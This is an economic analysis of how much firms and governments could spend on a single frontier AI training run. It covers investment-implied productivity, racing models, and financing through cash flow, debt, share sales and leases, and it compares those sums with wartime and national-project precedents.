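### Working backwards from observed investment

Wachter and Wachter take companies' investment as given and calculate what AI must be able to do for that investment to make sense, rather than assuming what AI can do and calculating how much to invest.

In the model, a firm invests until the last dollar just breaks even, so the amount of capital it wants is proportional to its productivity. If AI firms suddenly want 2.7 times as much capital, they must believe that their productivity has risen 2.7-fold.

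The five technology firms in the study invested $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that this only replaced worn-out equipment. At a quarter of the stock each year, that implies a stock of $620 billion. They put the five firms' investment from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion. This has to replace the old equipment for one year, enlarge the stock, and replace the new equipment for three more years:

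productivity multiple = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 1 − 0.25) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.25) = 2.69

The multiple doesn't change much with the life of the equipment, going from 2.3 for a six-year life to 3.0 for a three-year life. It depends more on how much of the 2022 spending was for AI. If half of the $155 billion went on things like warehouses, and firms kept spending that much on them, the multiple rises to 4.4. For individual firms, it ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

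The 2.7-fold rise applies only to the AI sector, which produced about 3 percent of output before the boom, so GDP ends up about 5 percent higher. Wachter and Wachter also describe futures in which one or two further jumps of the same size leave GDP 20 or 58 percent higher by 2030, but they simply assume a 50 percent chance of each jump. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, treats the 5 percent case as the most useful for decisions.

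The calculation's weakness is that it infers what managers believe, and managers may be wrong. Applied to telecom companies' spending on fibre in the late 1990s, it would also have implied a large jump in productivity. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this limitation, and their estimate holds only if firms as a group do not destroy value.

Shareholders seem to agree with the managers. According to Fortune's *What bubble?* (2026), a company's market value has in some cases risen by $25 million for every $15 million it invested in new capacity. But Aldasoro and colleagues point out that share prices have run far ahead of debt pricing, so lenders seem less convinced.

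A lower required return could also explain part of the boom, since the required return cancels out of the calculation only if it stayed the same. Caixin Global's *America risks an AI bubble while China risks falling behind* (2026) says the extra return American investors demand for holding shares has dropped to zero. If AI firms' required return fell from 15 to 10 percent, they would want 22 percent more capital even with no change in productivity, and the implied multiple would fall from 2.7 to 2.2. Wachter and Wachter think the required return has risen, if anything, because AI makes the future less certain.

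None of this sets a limit on a single training run, since a firm could expect a 2.7-fold gain and still not want to use a large part of its hardware to train one model.

### Racing for the prize

Firms may also overspend because they are competing for the same profits. In the standard textbook contest, n equal firms compete for one prize, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of total spending. Each then spends:

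prize × (n − 1) ÷ n²

Even when every firm acts sensibly, two rivals competing for a prize each spend a quarter of its value, or half in total. Five rivals each spend 16 percent, or 80 percent in total.

More rivals therefore raise the industry's total spending but lower what each one spends. For each of five developers to put one percent of US GDP, or $326 billion, into a training run, the prize would have to be worth about $2 trillion. If the largest run always won, instead of just having better odds, a developer might spend nearly the whole prize to stay ahead, and a prize slightly above $326 billion could be enough. How much a race raises the ceiling on a single run thus depends on how reliably the largest run produces the best model. So far it hasn't done so very reliably, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less compute than Grok 4 did in 2025.

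*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, estimates that investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about three times when demand responds less to price. It models firms competing for a few dominant positions and fits the model to company accounts and published deals. Firms also hurry to commit money early, often with debt or by taking stakes in each other, which makes a bust more likely. AI hardware has few other uses, so failing firms have to sell it cheaply, and busts are deeper after larger booms.

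Those ratios, applied to the nine cloud companies' $957 billion, would put efficient investment at about $640 billion or $320 billion, which is 0.5 or 0.25 percent of GWP. GATE's optimum is at least 30 times as high, mainly because the two models value AI differently. In GATE, AI eventually does all human work, whereas the race model starts from companies' current accounts and deals.

Racing also weakens the estimate by Wachter and Wachter, as they acknowledge. If a third of the investment since 2024 is excess, as a ratio of 1.5 implies, their formula gives a 1.9-fold productivity gain instead of a 2.7-fold one. If two thirds is excess, the gain is 1.2-fold. This calculation combines two models with somewhat different definitions, but it suggests how much of the inferred gain could come from rivalry.

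### Keeping the value

The opposite worry is that developers will earn very little from AI. Caixin Global argues that AI creates far more value than its developers can collect, because large models lack the network effects that protect a social network or a marketplace. If most of the benefit goes to others, private firms will invest less than would be best for society.

Decent evidence suggests that AI developers' leads are short. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds that a model stays at the frontier of quality and price for only a few months, and that prices have fallen a lot. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* contrasts AI developers with Google, whose search engine improved with use and had far more data than Microsoft's by 2008. An AI developer's advantage over openly available models is much smaller. The data that would improve a model for a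 particular business is stored on that business's own servers, and contracts usually forbid the developer to train on it. The essay allows that developers might still build a lasting lead in some areas, such as coding, and treats self-improving AI as the extreme case.

Firms may overspend on AI training because each hopes to dominate the market, then find that none can and that they keep little of the value they create. Investment would then be too high for the profits available, but still too low for the benefit to society. A race like this can push spending above a profit-based ceiling for a few years, but it can't last, because investors eventually notice that the returns aren't coming. After that, the ceiling depends on how much of the value developers can keep.

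This matters more for a training run than for hardware, which can later serve other customers. If the run itself uses up one percent of GWP, as Davidson's ceiling allows, the model has to earn that back before a better or cheaper one replaces it. For a 10 percent return, the model must earn $738 billion a year after running costs if it earns for two years, or $1.4 trillion if it earns for only one. The one-year figure is 2.2 percent of the world's labour income. If the developer keeps only a tenth of the value, the model must create benefits worth 22 percent of labour income in that one year.

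These figures are somewhat too high, because old models lose their value gradually and lessons from one training run carry over to the next. If spending were one percent of US GDP, the figures would be about a quarter as large. A model that lasts one year would then have to create value equal to 5.6 percent of world labour income if the developer keeps a tenth of that value, or 1.1 percent if it keeps half.

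## How much firms could finance

A single company could probably finance a training system with an upfront price of one percent of US GDP, or $326 billion, if it spent well over half of two years' investment on it. A system priced at one percent of GWP, or $1.28 trillion, would cost more than any one company could raise today. If the run itself had to use up $326 billion, as Cotra's ceiling allows, the campus would cost at least $1.8 trillion, more than TrendForce expects the nine largest cloud companies combined to invest in 2027.

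### Cash flow and bonds

Operating cash flow is the money a business brings in after paying its running costs and before buying any equipment. In 2020 the five largest American spenders, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, had combined capital expenditure of about $97 billion, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. By 2025 it had passed $400 billion. The $800 billion or more that he projects for 2026 exceeds their combined operating cash flow for the first time. The five could pay for a $326 billion system out of a year's cash flow if they gave up roughly 40 percent of their other investment. A $1.28 trillion system would take more than a year and a half of that cash flow.

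Free cash flow, the operating cash left after capital expenditure, is falling sharply. Fitzgerald finds that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had a combined $62 billion over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the latest quarter it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. In *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*, Gibson (2026) reports that the credit rating agency S&P expects free cash flow to be negative in both 2026 and 2027 at all six companies it studied, the five above and SpaceX, and doesn't expect a recovery until 2029.

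Amazon (2026) reports operating cash flow of $168.3 billion for the year to September, about half of the smaller one-percent sum. Its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion, down from $14.8 billion the year before. A company with negative free cash flow has to borrow, sell shares or run down its savings.

Large companies mostly borrow by selling bonds, which they repay with interest from future income. They can borrow only as much as lenders think they can safely repay from that income. Suppose Amazon borrowed the price of a whole training system at an illustrative 5 percent interest rate and repaid it in equal yearly amounts.

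| Sum borrowed | Yearly payment over 10 years | Share of Amazon's operating cash flow | Yearly payment over 4 years | Share of Amazon's operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $326 billion | $42 billion | 25% | $92 billion | 55% |
| $1.28 trillion | $166 billion | 99% | $361 billion | 214% |

The ten-year loan for $326 billion looks affordable even if the system never earns anything, though Amazon would have to cut some other projects to make the payments, because those projects already take more than its whole operating cash flow. The four-year columns matter because chips may not last much longer than that, and a lender who takes them as security will want the money back before they are worthless.

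### New shares and sovereign funds

A company never has to repay the money it raises by selling new shares, so this kind of financing suits a developer that is still losing money. But it leaves the existing owners with a smaller part of the company.

The largest sale of this kind took place in November 2026, when Anthropic listed on the stock market (Anthropic, 2026). Investors paid $93.5 billion for shares, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to earlier shareholders. Anthropic sold another $26.0 billion of shares to seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It therefore received $117.6 billion before fees, or 0.36 percent of US GDP. The previous record for a listing was SpaceX's $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic had also raised $65 billion privately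 in May, so it took in about $183 billion within six months.

That is more than half of the smaller one-percent sum, and a single AI developer received it. The listing valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). If Anthropic sold another $326 billion of shares at the same price, the buyers would own 18 percent of the company. If it sold $1.28 trillion, they would own 46 percent. These percentages are probably too low, because even the smaller sale would be almost three times as large as November's, and the price would probably fall well before the last share was sold.

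OpenAI still raises money privately and has put off any stock market listing until 2027. It recently raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

Some of the private money comes from sovereign funds, which invest a state's savings. GIC, a Singaporean sovereign fund, lists Abu Dhabi's MGX and Singapore's Temasek among the significant investors in Anthropic's May round. Cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of that round, and the other investors supplied $50 billion. Many of those others were ordinary fund managers, so sovereign funds must have supplied less than $50 billion. Sovereign funds also have good reason to limit how much they put into one company. If a fund with $1 trillion were willing to risk 5 percent of it on a single project, a developer would need seven such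 funds to raise $326 billion and about 26 to raise $1.28 trillion.

### Hyperion and borrowing against a promise to pay

Companies can also use a data centre without buying it. Van Nieuwerburgh's main example is Hyperion, a data centre campus in Louisiana that Meta will rent. The campus belongs to a joint venture, a separate company owned by Meta and outside investors. Meta promises to pay rent once the campus is ready. The joint venture uses this promise to borrow most of the construction cost, and later repays the lenders from the rent. The debt belongs to the joint venture, so Meta's own borrowing looks lower than if it had built the campus itself.

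Meta owns 20 percent of Hyperion, in Louisiana, and of a similar project in Texas. According to Fitzgerald, the two should cost $41 billion, of which Meta has promised $8.2 billion. Other investors and lenders must provide the remaining $32.8 billion. Meta starts paying rent in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029. If the $32.8 billion were all a 20-year loan at 6 percent, the yearly payment would be $2.9 billion, about 2 percent of what Meta is investing this year.

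Long loans make sense for buildings and power lines, but about two thirds of the price of an AI campus is computing equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that investors are starting to finance chips in the same way. A rough estimate assumes that loans for the buildings and power supply are repaid over 20 years and loans for the equipment over five, again at 6 percent. The tenant of a $326 billion system would then have to pay about $62 billion a year, before electricity and any profit for the owners, and the tenant of a $1.28 trillion system about $243 billion.

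Anthropic already has obligations on the smaller of these scales. It must pay $70.7 billion under its purchase and lease agreements in the twelve months from October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). If all of that were rent for one campus, it would support a system costing slightly more than one percent of US GDP. The money actually pays for many data centres and several kinds of chip, most of which serve customers or run experiments.

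Anthropic owns very little of the computing infrastructure it uses. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that the company spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, up from about $50 billion six months earlier. Anthropic tries to reserve buildings early and choose the chips later. Landlords, cloud companies and chip owners provide the money, and some can do so only because Anthropic has promised to pay.

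Lenders value a promise to pay from a developer that loses money less than one from Meta, so a stronger company often has to guarantee it. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a loan of about $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging in June 2026. A separate company would use the money to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. This is private credit, in which investment firms lend directly or find other lenders without a public bond sale. About $31 billion of the debt was in the safer classes, whose holders get paid first. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, agreed to cover part of the loss on these classes if the chips turned out to be worth too little. Forkast describes the safer debt as relying on Broadcom's credit, not Anthropic's. Private credit of this kind can therefore grow only as long as suppliers are willing to guarantee their customers'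 debts. A $326 billion system would require about nine loans of this size.

Some commitments can be cancelled early. Anthropic also rents capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which would total roughly $45 billion. But either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026), so a lender can count on only about $3.75 billion of that rent.

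### One company's budget against one percent

Amazon has the largest budget of any firm. It is investing $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). For 2027 it has promised only to spend "meaningfully more". It would need to spend 48 percent more to reach $326 billion. If its spending grew by 60 percent, as TrendForce forecasts for the nine largest cloud companies combined, it would invest about $350 billion in 2027, slightly more than one percent of US GDP. Amazon would have to keep up that growth until 2030 to reach $1.28 trillion a year.

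Google is close behind at $195 billion to $205 billion this year, with a "significant" increase to come. Neither company plans to put a whole year's budget into one system.

The next table compares what one company has earned, raised or promised with the two ceilings. The yearly revenue figures are the latest pace of sales extended to a full year.

| Amount | | Share of $326 billion | Share of $1.28 trillion |
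|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's investment in 2026 | $220 billion | 67% | 17% |
| Anthropic's new money from shares, May and November 2026 | $183 billion | 56% | 14% |
| Anthropic's yearly revenue, October 2026 | $81 billion | 25% | 6% |
| Anthropic's commitments, next 12 months | $70.7 billion | 22% | 6% |
| Anthropic's commitments to the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion | 139% | 35% |
| All of Anthropic's commitments, to 2045 | $900.9 billion | 276% | 70% |
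| OpenAI's yearly revenue, November 2026 | $50 billion | 15% | 4% |
| OpenAI's planned compute spending over several years | $856 billion | 263% | 67% |

The last rows for each developer look enormous because they are totals over many years. After the next twelve months, Anthropic's commitments through 2030 average about $117 billion a year, 45 percent more than its current revenue. Revenue growth of that size would be modest for a company whose revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. But Anthropic's losses grew in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026).

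OpenAI is further from covering its own costs. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). But its adjusted losses widened (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026), and its compute bill for this year is about $50 billion. In February it told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending. By July the plan had grown to $856 billion (Stan, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026). OpenAI also projected that it would use up $278 billion of cash, so it needs more than twice as much outside money as Anthropic raised in November.

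### Whether money runs out first

Chips are poor security for a loan because they lose value quickly. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues used, a chip keeps only 52 percent of its value after two years. If a lender finances 80 percent of the price and the borrower repays the loan in equal yearly parts over five years, the debt always stays a little below the value of the chips. With a ten-year loan, the borrower would still owe 64 percent of the original price after two years, and seizing the chips would not cover the debt. The shortage of 2026 has helped lenders for now by raising rental prices. A glut would lower them and hurt every loan of this kind at once.

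Some of Anthropic's power agreements last 20 years, while its chip leases from Broadcom last five. Lenders who finance gas plants and grid connections therefore depend on Anthropic, or a replacement, renting several more generations of chips.

There are also few tenants. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion to four companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. At the end of June, Anthropic's own customers were under contract to buy about $10.8 billion of its services, 4 percent of the $265.6 billion it had agreed to buy from suppliers by then. Most customers pay for what they use and can leave with little or no notice. Google and Microsoft also bought shares in the November sale, so if Anthropic's revenue fell sharply, they could lose both a customer and an investment.

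It is also hard to tell how much firms owe. Press estimates of Anthropic's total commitments rose from as much as $750 billion in late October to $900.9 billion two weeks later, partly because of new agreements and partly because the categories in its prospectus overlap. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that separate companies like the one behind Hyperion can carry heavy debt while the tenant's own accounts look safe. Lenders who can't add up these obligations may lend too much at first and then stop suddenly. AI spending would then be more likely to collapse, as railroad and telecom investment did when those booms ended, than to level off at a ceiling.

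Revenue is growing fast enough to keep raising the limit on what firms can finance. Amazon's cloud sales grew 39 percent in the past year, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects growth of more than 40 percent in each of the next two. Amazon also has $578 billion in unfilled orders (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*), though some of them presumably come from the same few AI developers. If Amazon's operating cash flow keeps growing 29 percent a year, it will pass $326 billion in the spring of 2029 and $1.28 trillion in 2034.

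Anthropic's finances have improved even faster. Its computing costs fell from 160 percent of revenue in 2025 to 55 percent in the first half of 2026. At 55 percent, it could pay a compute bill of $326 billion a year once its revenue reached about $590 billion, roughly seven times the present pace. A bill of $1.28 trillion would require revenue of $2.3 trillion. Oracle's experience also suggests that lenders are still willing to finance AI infrastructure. ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026) reports that by November Oracle had secured all the money for its current round of investment, including what it is building for OpenAI, although some of the money came from suppliers.

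Investment has been growing faster than the income that funds it. If Amazon invests about $350 billion in 2027 while its operating cash flow grows at the present rate, it will need about $120 billion from elsewhere, almost three times the recent shortfall and slightly more than Anthropic raised in its record sale. Several companies would need similar sums that year. Shareholders are already nervous, and Amazon's shares fell 7 percent after its October results, although Jassy insisted "we can fund this plan". OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion from September to the end of November, and its quarter was running almost 20 percent below its projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

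Finance will therefore probably slow the growth of AI investment in 2027 or 2028 without ending it. S&P assumes something similar in its models, with revenue accelerating and capital expenditure growing more slowly from 2028. Epoch AI reaches a compatible conclusion by looking at chips. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, keeping up fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its investment every year. Investment could grow that fast from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 only if AI sped up the whole economy.

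A system costing one percent of US GDP could still come before 2030 in that case, because one company could spread the price over two or three years and borrow part of it. A training run that used up the same amount would be much harder to finance, because it would leave lenders nothing to seize. Loans can provide cash, but the cost must ultimately be covered by revenue or shareholders. A year of Anthropic's revenue at its latest pace, plus everything it raised from shares in May and November, comes to only $264 billion.

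## How much a state could spend, in war and in peace

A government can borrow against future taxes, so it could pay for a training run even if the run left no assets for lenders to seize. In wartime it can also spend far more than one percent of GDP. The United States spent about 38 percent of GDP on defence in 1944, and Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union each put more than half of their national income into the war. But no single American weapons programme took more than a small share of that spending, and the US government's main AI programme today has commitments worth about 0.015 percent of GDP. A frightened government could probably pay for a training system costing one or two percent of GDP. Getting the chips would be harder, because private companies own most of them.

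### Mobilisation in the Second World War

The official American figures come from *Federal receipts, outlays, surplus or deficit, and debt*, a table of federal budget totals as shares of GDP. Other measures of peak American defence spending range from 36 percent to the St. Louis Fed's "more than 40%", depending on which spending they include and when their year starts.

| Country | 1940 | 1942 | Peak |
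|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.7% | 17.8% | 37.9% (1944) |
| Britain | 44% | 52% | 55% (1943) |
| Soviet Union | 17% | 61% | 61% (1942 and 1943) |
| Germany | 40% | 64% | 70% (1943) |

The American row uses fiscal years and GDP, while the others use calendar years and slightly different measures of national income. Germany took goods and money from the countries it occupied, and Britain and the Soviet Union received American aid, so the shares don't show exactly what each population gave up.

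Taxes paid for less than half of the American war effort, $136.8 billion of $304 billion, according to Christopher Tassava's history of the American war economy. The number of people who owed federal tax rose from 4 million in 1939 to 43 million in 1945, and employers began to deduct it from pay. The government borrowed the rest. By 1946, 85 million Americans had bought more than $185 billion of war bonds, although the interest didn't keep up with inflation. The federal deficit reached 30 percent of GDP in 1943, and debt held by the public rose from 44 percent of GDP in 1940 to 109 percent in 1946.

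Government spending alone would mostly have pushed up prices, since civilians wanted the same goods. The government therefore controlled prices and rationed scarce goods. Inflation fell from 10.3 percent a year just before the strictest controls to 3.5 percent under them, then jumped to 28 percent when they ended. From late 1942 the War Production Board also decided how much steel, aluminium and copper each industrial user received. Suppliers used priority ratings to determine whose orders to fill first, and the Manhattan Project had one of the highest ratings.

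Even this system had limits. In late 1942 the board's head, Donald Nelson, argued that all-out production in 1943 would damage the country's ability to produce later, and persuaded the military to reduce its demands.

Much of the war effort used workers and factories that had been idle. Unemployment fell from 14.6 percent of the labour force in 1940 to 1.2 percent in 1944, and output grew by about half between 1939 and 1944 after adjusting for inflation. A government that started near full employment would have to take more workers and factories away from other uses.

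Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* finds that munitions production mostly grew at 20 to 45 percent a year in the countries he looked at, and at up to 80 percent in the United States. These are continuous rates, equivalent to yearly increases of 22 to 57 percent, and up to a little more than a doubling in the United States. The American index that Tassava reports rose even faster, about 2.5-fold a year from 1939 to 1943, because it started from a very low level.

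| American output | 1943 level (1939 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Munitions | 38 |
| Aircraft | 28 |
| Ships | 18 |
| Aluminium | 5.6 |
| Steel | 2.0 |

Steel output only doubled while munitions output rose 38-fold. Factories made more weapons largely by giving up other products, such as cars. Davidson points out that much of the growth came from refitting existing factories, which isn't possible for the most advanced chips. A government could still order chip makers to stop making phone processors and make AI chips instead. But Europe 2031's forecast is already close to what chip makers could produce if half of all EUV capacity went to AI, so redirecting the other half would only about double the supply. The world's AI compute is already growing 2.2-fold a year, about as fast as munitions output grew in Davidson's fastest wartime case.

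### How much went to one weapon

At the peak of the war, the United States spent one percent of a year's GDP on defence about every ten days, spread across thousands of different things. Brookings compares the Manhattan Project with other wartime spending in 1996 dollars, and puts the total cost of the war at about $3.3 trillion. The table adds the B-29 bomber, with the production cost of about $2.5 billion given earlier converted to 1996 dollars at the rate Brookings uses for the Manhattan Project.

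| Programme | Cost in 1996 dollars | Share of the war's cost |
|---|---|---|
| All tanks | $64 billion | 1.9% |
| Artillery, except heavy field guns | $33.6 billion | 1.0% |
| Bombs, mines and grenades | $31.5 billion | 1.0% |
| B-29 bombers, excluding development | About $29 billion | 0.9% |
| Small arms, excluding ammunition | $24 billion | 0.7% |
| Manhattan Project, to August 1945 | $20 billion | 0.6% |

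All the tanks together cost only about 0.6 percent of 1944 GDP a year over four years. The B-29 was the most expensive single weapon. NDTV's *Why the B-29 Superfortress Was WWII's Costliest and Most Advanced Bomber*, citing the BBC, puts its cost at more than $55 billion in today's money, a figure adjusted only for inflation. Its production cost was about 1.2 percent of 1944 GDP, and the same share of today's economy is about $380 billion.

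One could also count the B-29 and the atomic bomb as a single weapon, since the bomb needed a plane to carry it. Together they cost about 2.2 percent of a year's GDP, spread over several years. The same share of today's GDP would be about $700 billion. This is the largest American precedent for spending on one weapon system, though the combined figure is generous because most B-29s carried ordinary bombs.

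During World War II, U.S. officials had to divide the war budget among many urgent needs. A war today would make more money available to an AI project, but the project would also face more competition for it from drones, missiles, ships and soldiers' pay. AI would get a much larger share than the B-29 bomber did only if leaders believed it could replace many other weapons or decide the war by itself.

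### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

In July 2025 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run a US national AI project could carry out. In its scenario, the government starts the project, brings private companies' chips under one organisation, and spends the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or NASA did at its peak. Matching NASA's peak share would mean spending $244 billion a year. The analysis focuses on physical limits and assumes money and political support are available.

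Epoch AI first calculated how much compute three years of that budget would buy:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4 × 2 = 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

The 0.8 is the share of the budget spent on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with each year's dollars buying 30 percent more computing power than the previous year's. Each dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 chips buys 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second, and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips do useful work at 40 percent of their theoretical speed. The final 2 accounts for switching to less precise arithmetic, which runs twice as fast. At the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, the budget and the training run would be half as large.

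Epoch AI also estimated how many chips the country would have. It valued the AI hardware already in the United States at about $99 billion and projected that buyers would add about $230 billion a year. That would amount to about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, which Epoch AI estimates could do 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. With the same utilisation and precision as in the first calculation, the total is closer to 1.9 × 10^29. Epoch AI's headline figure of 2 × 10^29 therefore seems reasonable if the project uses all of those chips.

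A run of that size would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 and 500 times as much as Grok 3, the largest run known at the time. Epoch AI thought a national project could reach this level about two years ahead of the existing trend. Pooling the country's compute without extra spending would give the largest project four to five times as many chips and bring progress forward by about a year.

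A government that matched NASA's peak share of GDP for three years would spend $244 billion a year, or $732 billion in total. That is 2.2 percent of this year's GDP, close to the share that the B-29 and the atomic bomb together cost in their day. If the hardware lasts four years, a 100-day training run would use up only about $50 billion of the total. That is 0.15 percent of GDP, less than a sixth of Cotra's ceiling.

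Epoch AI estimated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. Power plants above 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build, but developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas generation in 2027, much of it for data centres. The government could direct that power to the project under the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first. New generating capacity for the whole cluster might cost about $8 billion, so the project could afford to pay extra to build faster.

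Epoch AI also named several weaknesses in the calculation. A national project might come about during a war, for example over Taiwan, and Nvidia would then be less likely to have enough chips to supply it. Developers normally scale up in steps and test each one, and more money can't easily speed up these tests. The calculation also leaves out the effect of so much extra demand on chip prices. And the government might never start such a project.

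### What 2026 has changed

The government budget Epoch AI imagined, set at NASA's peak share, would be $244 billion a year. In July 2025, Epoch AI expected all American buyers together to spend about that much a year on AI hardware. Companies now spend much more. The nine largest cloud companies are investing $957 billion worldwide this year, so the government budget would add only about a quarter to their spending.

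The United States will also probably have more chips than Epoch AI expected. About 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. If the total keeps growing 2.2-fold a year, it will reach about 77 million by the end of 2027. If 70 percent of them are in the United States, the share Epoch AI assumes for investment, the country will have about 54 million, twice Epoch AI's earlier estimate. A project that needed 27 million could then leave half of the country's chips with their current users. It would still use about 35 percent of the world's AI compute for 100 days. That is a little under 10 percent of a year's supply, almost exactly Davidson's practical limit for one run.

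Timing has become a bigger problem because no American project of this kind started in 2025. One that began in January 2027 and took three years would finish at the end of 2029. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, they would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in early 2029 without government help. That trend could easily slow, since developers have recently built some of their best models with much smaller runs. But if it continues, a government could reach that scale sooner only by spending much more than $244 billion a year or by taking over chips that companies already have.

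The power estimate now looks too low. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, or 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 27 million would need about 29 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, so a cluster of only 2027 chips might need 15 gigawatts, still twice the published estimate. Epoch AI may have lowered its power estimate to match its 40 percent utilisation figure, but a chip that does useful work at 40 percent of its theoretical speed can still draw most of its full power.

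At 15 gigawatts, the cluster would need more power than all of the new gas generation that Epoch AI counted on would supply, so the project would probably have to spread the training run over several sites. The country's existing data centres already have power, which is another reason to pool them instead of building one campus.

Because of this year's chip shortage, a government that tried to spend another $244 billion a year would also either pay higher prices or take chips from other buyers.

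### What governments fund now

A national AI project has had official support in Washington since November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made it the top recommendation of its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commission advises Congress and has no budget for such a project itself. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, it wanted Congress to fund a race to AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. It recommended multi-year contracts for companies and a "DX" rating, the military's highest priority for orders, similar to the Manhattan Project's wartime rating. But it didn't say how much to spend, as Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* points out.

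The Department of Energy has repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project, but the federal effort so far is much smaller. The department leads the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025 and which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). By July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). That is 0.015 percent of US GDP, or about a tenth of OpenAI's compute budget for this year.

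The money is also spread across many projects. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 278 awards from a $293 million call for proposals, an average of about $1 million each. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to build and run nuclear plants more cheaply. Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) reports that the department added $159 million of awards in October. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects.

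Researchers in these projects get access to AI models from industry partners and to government supercomputers. Genesis therefore pays mainly for using AI in science, and none of its awards resembles a plan to train a frontier model. It is a poor guide to what the government would spend on AGI, but it shows how little the commission's proposal has changed the budget so far.

China's government spends more openly on the industry itself. In May 2024 its finance ministry and large state banks set up the third phase of the national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, then about $47.5 billion. That is 0.22 percent of China's GDP this year, but the fund will invest it over many years and in all kinds of chips. A national AI fund followed in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, or 0.04 percent of GDP. These funds leave out cheap loans, local subsidies and spending by state-owned companies, so they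 understate the state's role. Even so, spending one percent of GDP, or $216 billion, in a single year would take several times the chip fund's entire capital.

The Gulf states are a different case because their savings are large compared with their economies. The United Arab Emirates produces roughly $0.6 trillion a year, so one percent of its GDP is about $6 billion. A system costing one percent of US GDP would take more than half of the UAE's yearly output. Abu Dhabi's state fund MGX, one of the investors in Anthropic's May round, can make large investments because it draws on wealth the emirate has saved over decades. A share of GDP is therefore a poor measure of a Gulf state's spending ceiling, which depends on the size of its funds and how much risk it accepts in one investment.

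### What could take a state past one percent

American history suggests that a visible threat can lead a state to raise spending sharply even before it is at war. US defence spending rose from 1.7 percent of GDP in fiscal year 1940 to 5.6 percent in fiscal year 1941, which ended in June 1941, more than five months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. By then Germany had defeated France and bombed Britain. High unemployment in the United States made the increase in spending easier.

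The Korean War is a better comparison for a modern economy. It was a limited war far from the United States, yet defence spending rose from 5.0 percent of GDP in 1950 to 14.1 percent in 1953. The government covered most of this from taxes. Federal receipts rose from 14.4 to 18.7 percent of GDP, and the debt shrank relative to GDP. Defence spending then stayed above 7 percent of GDP until 1971, because American leaders continued to fear the Soviet Union.

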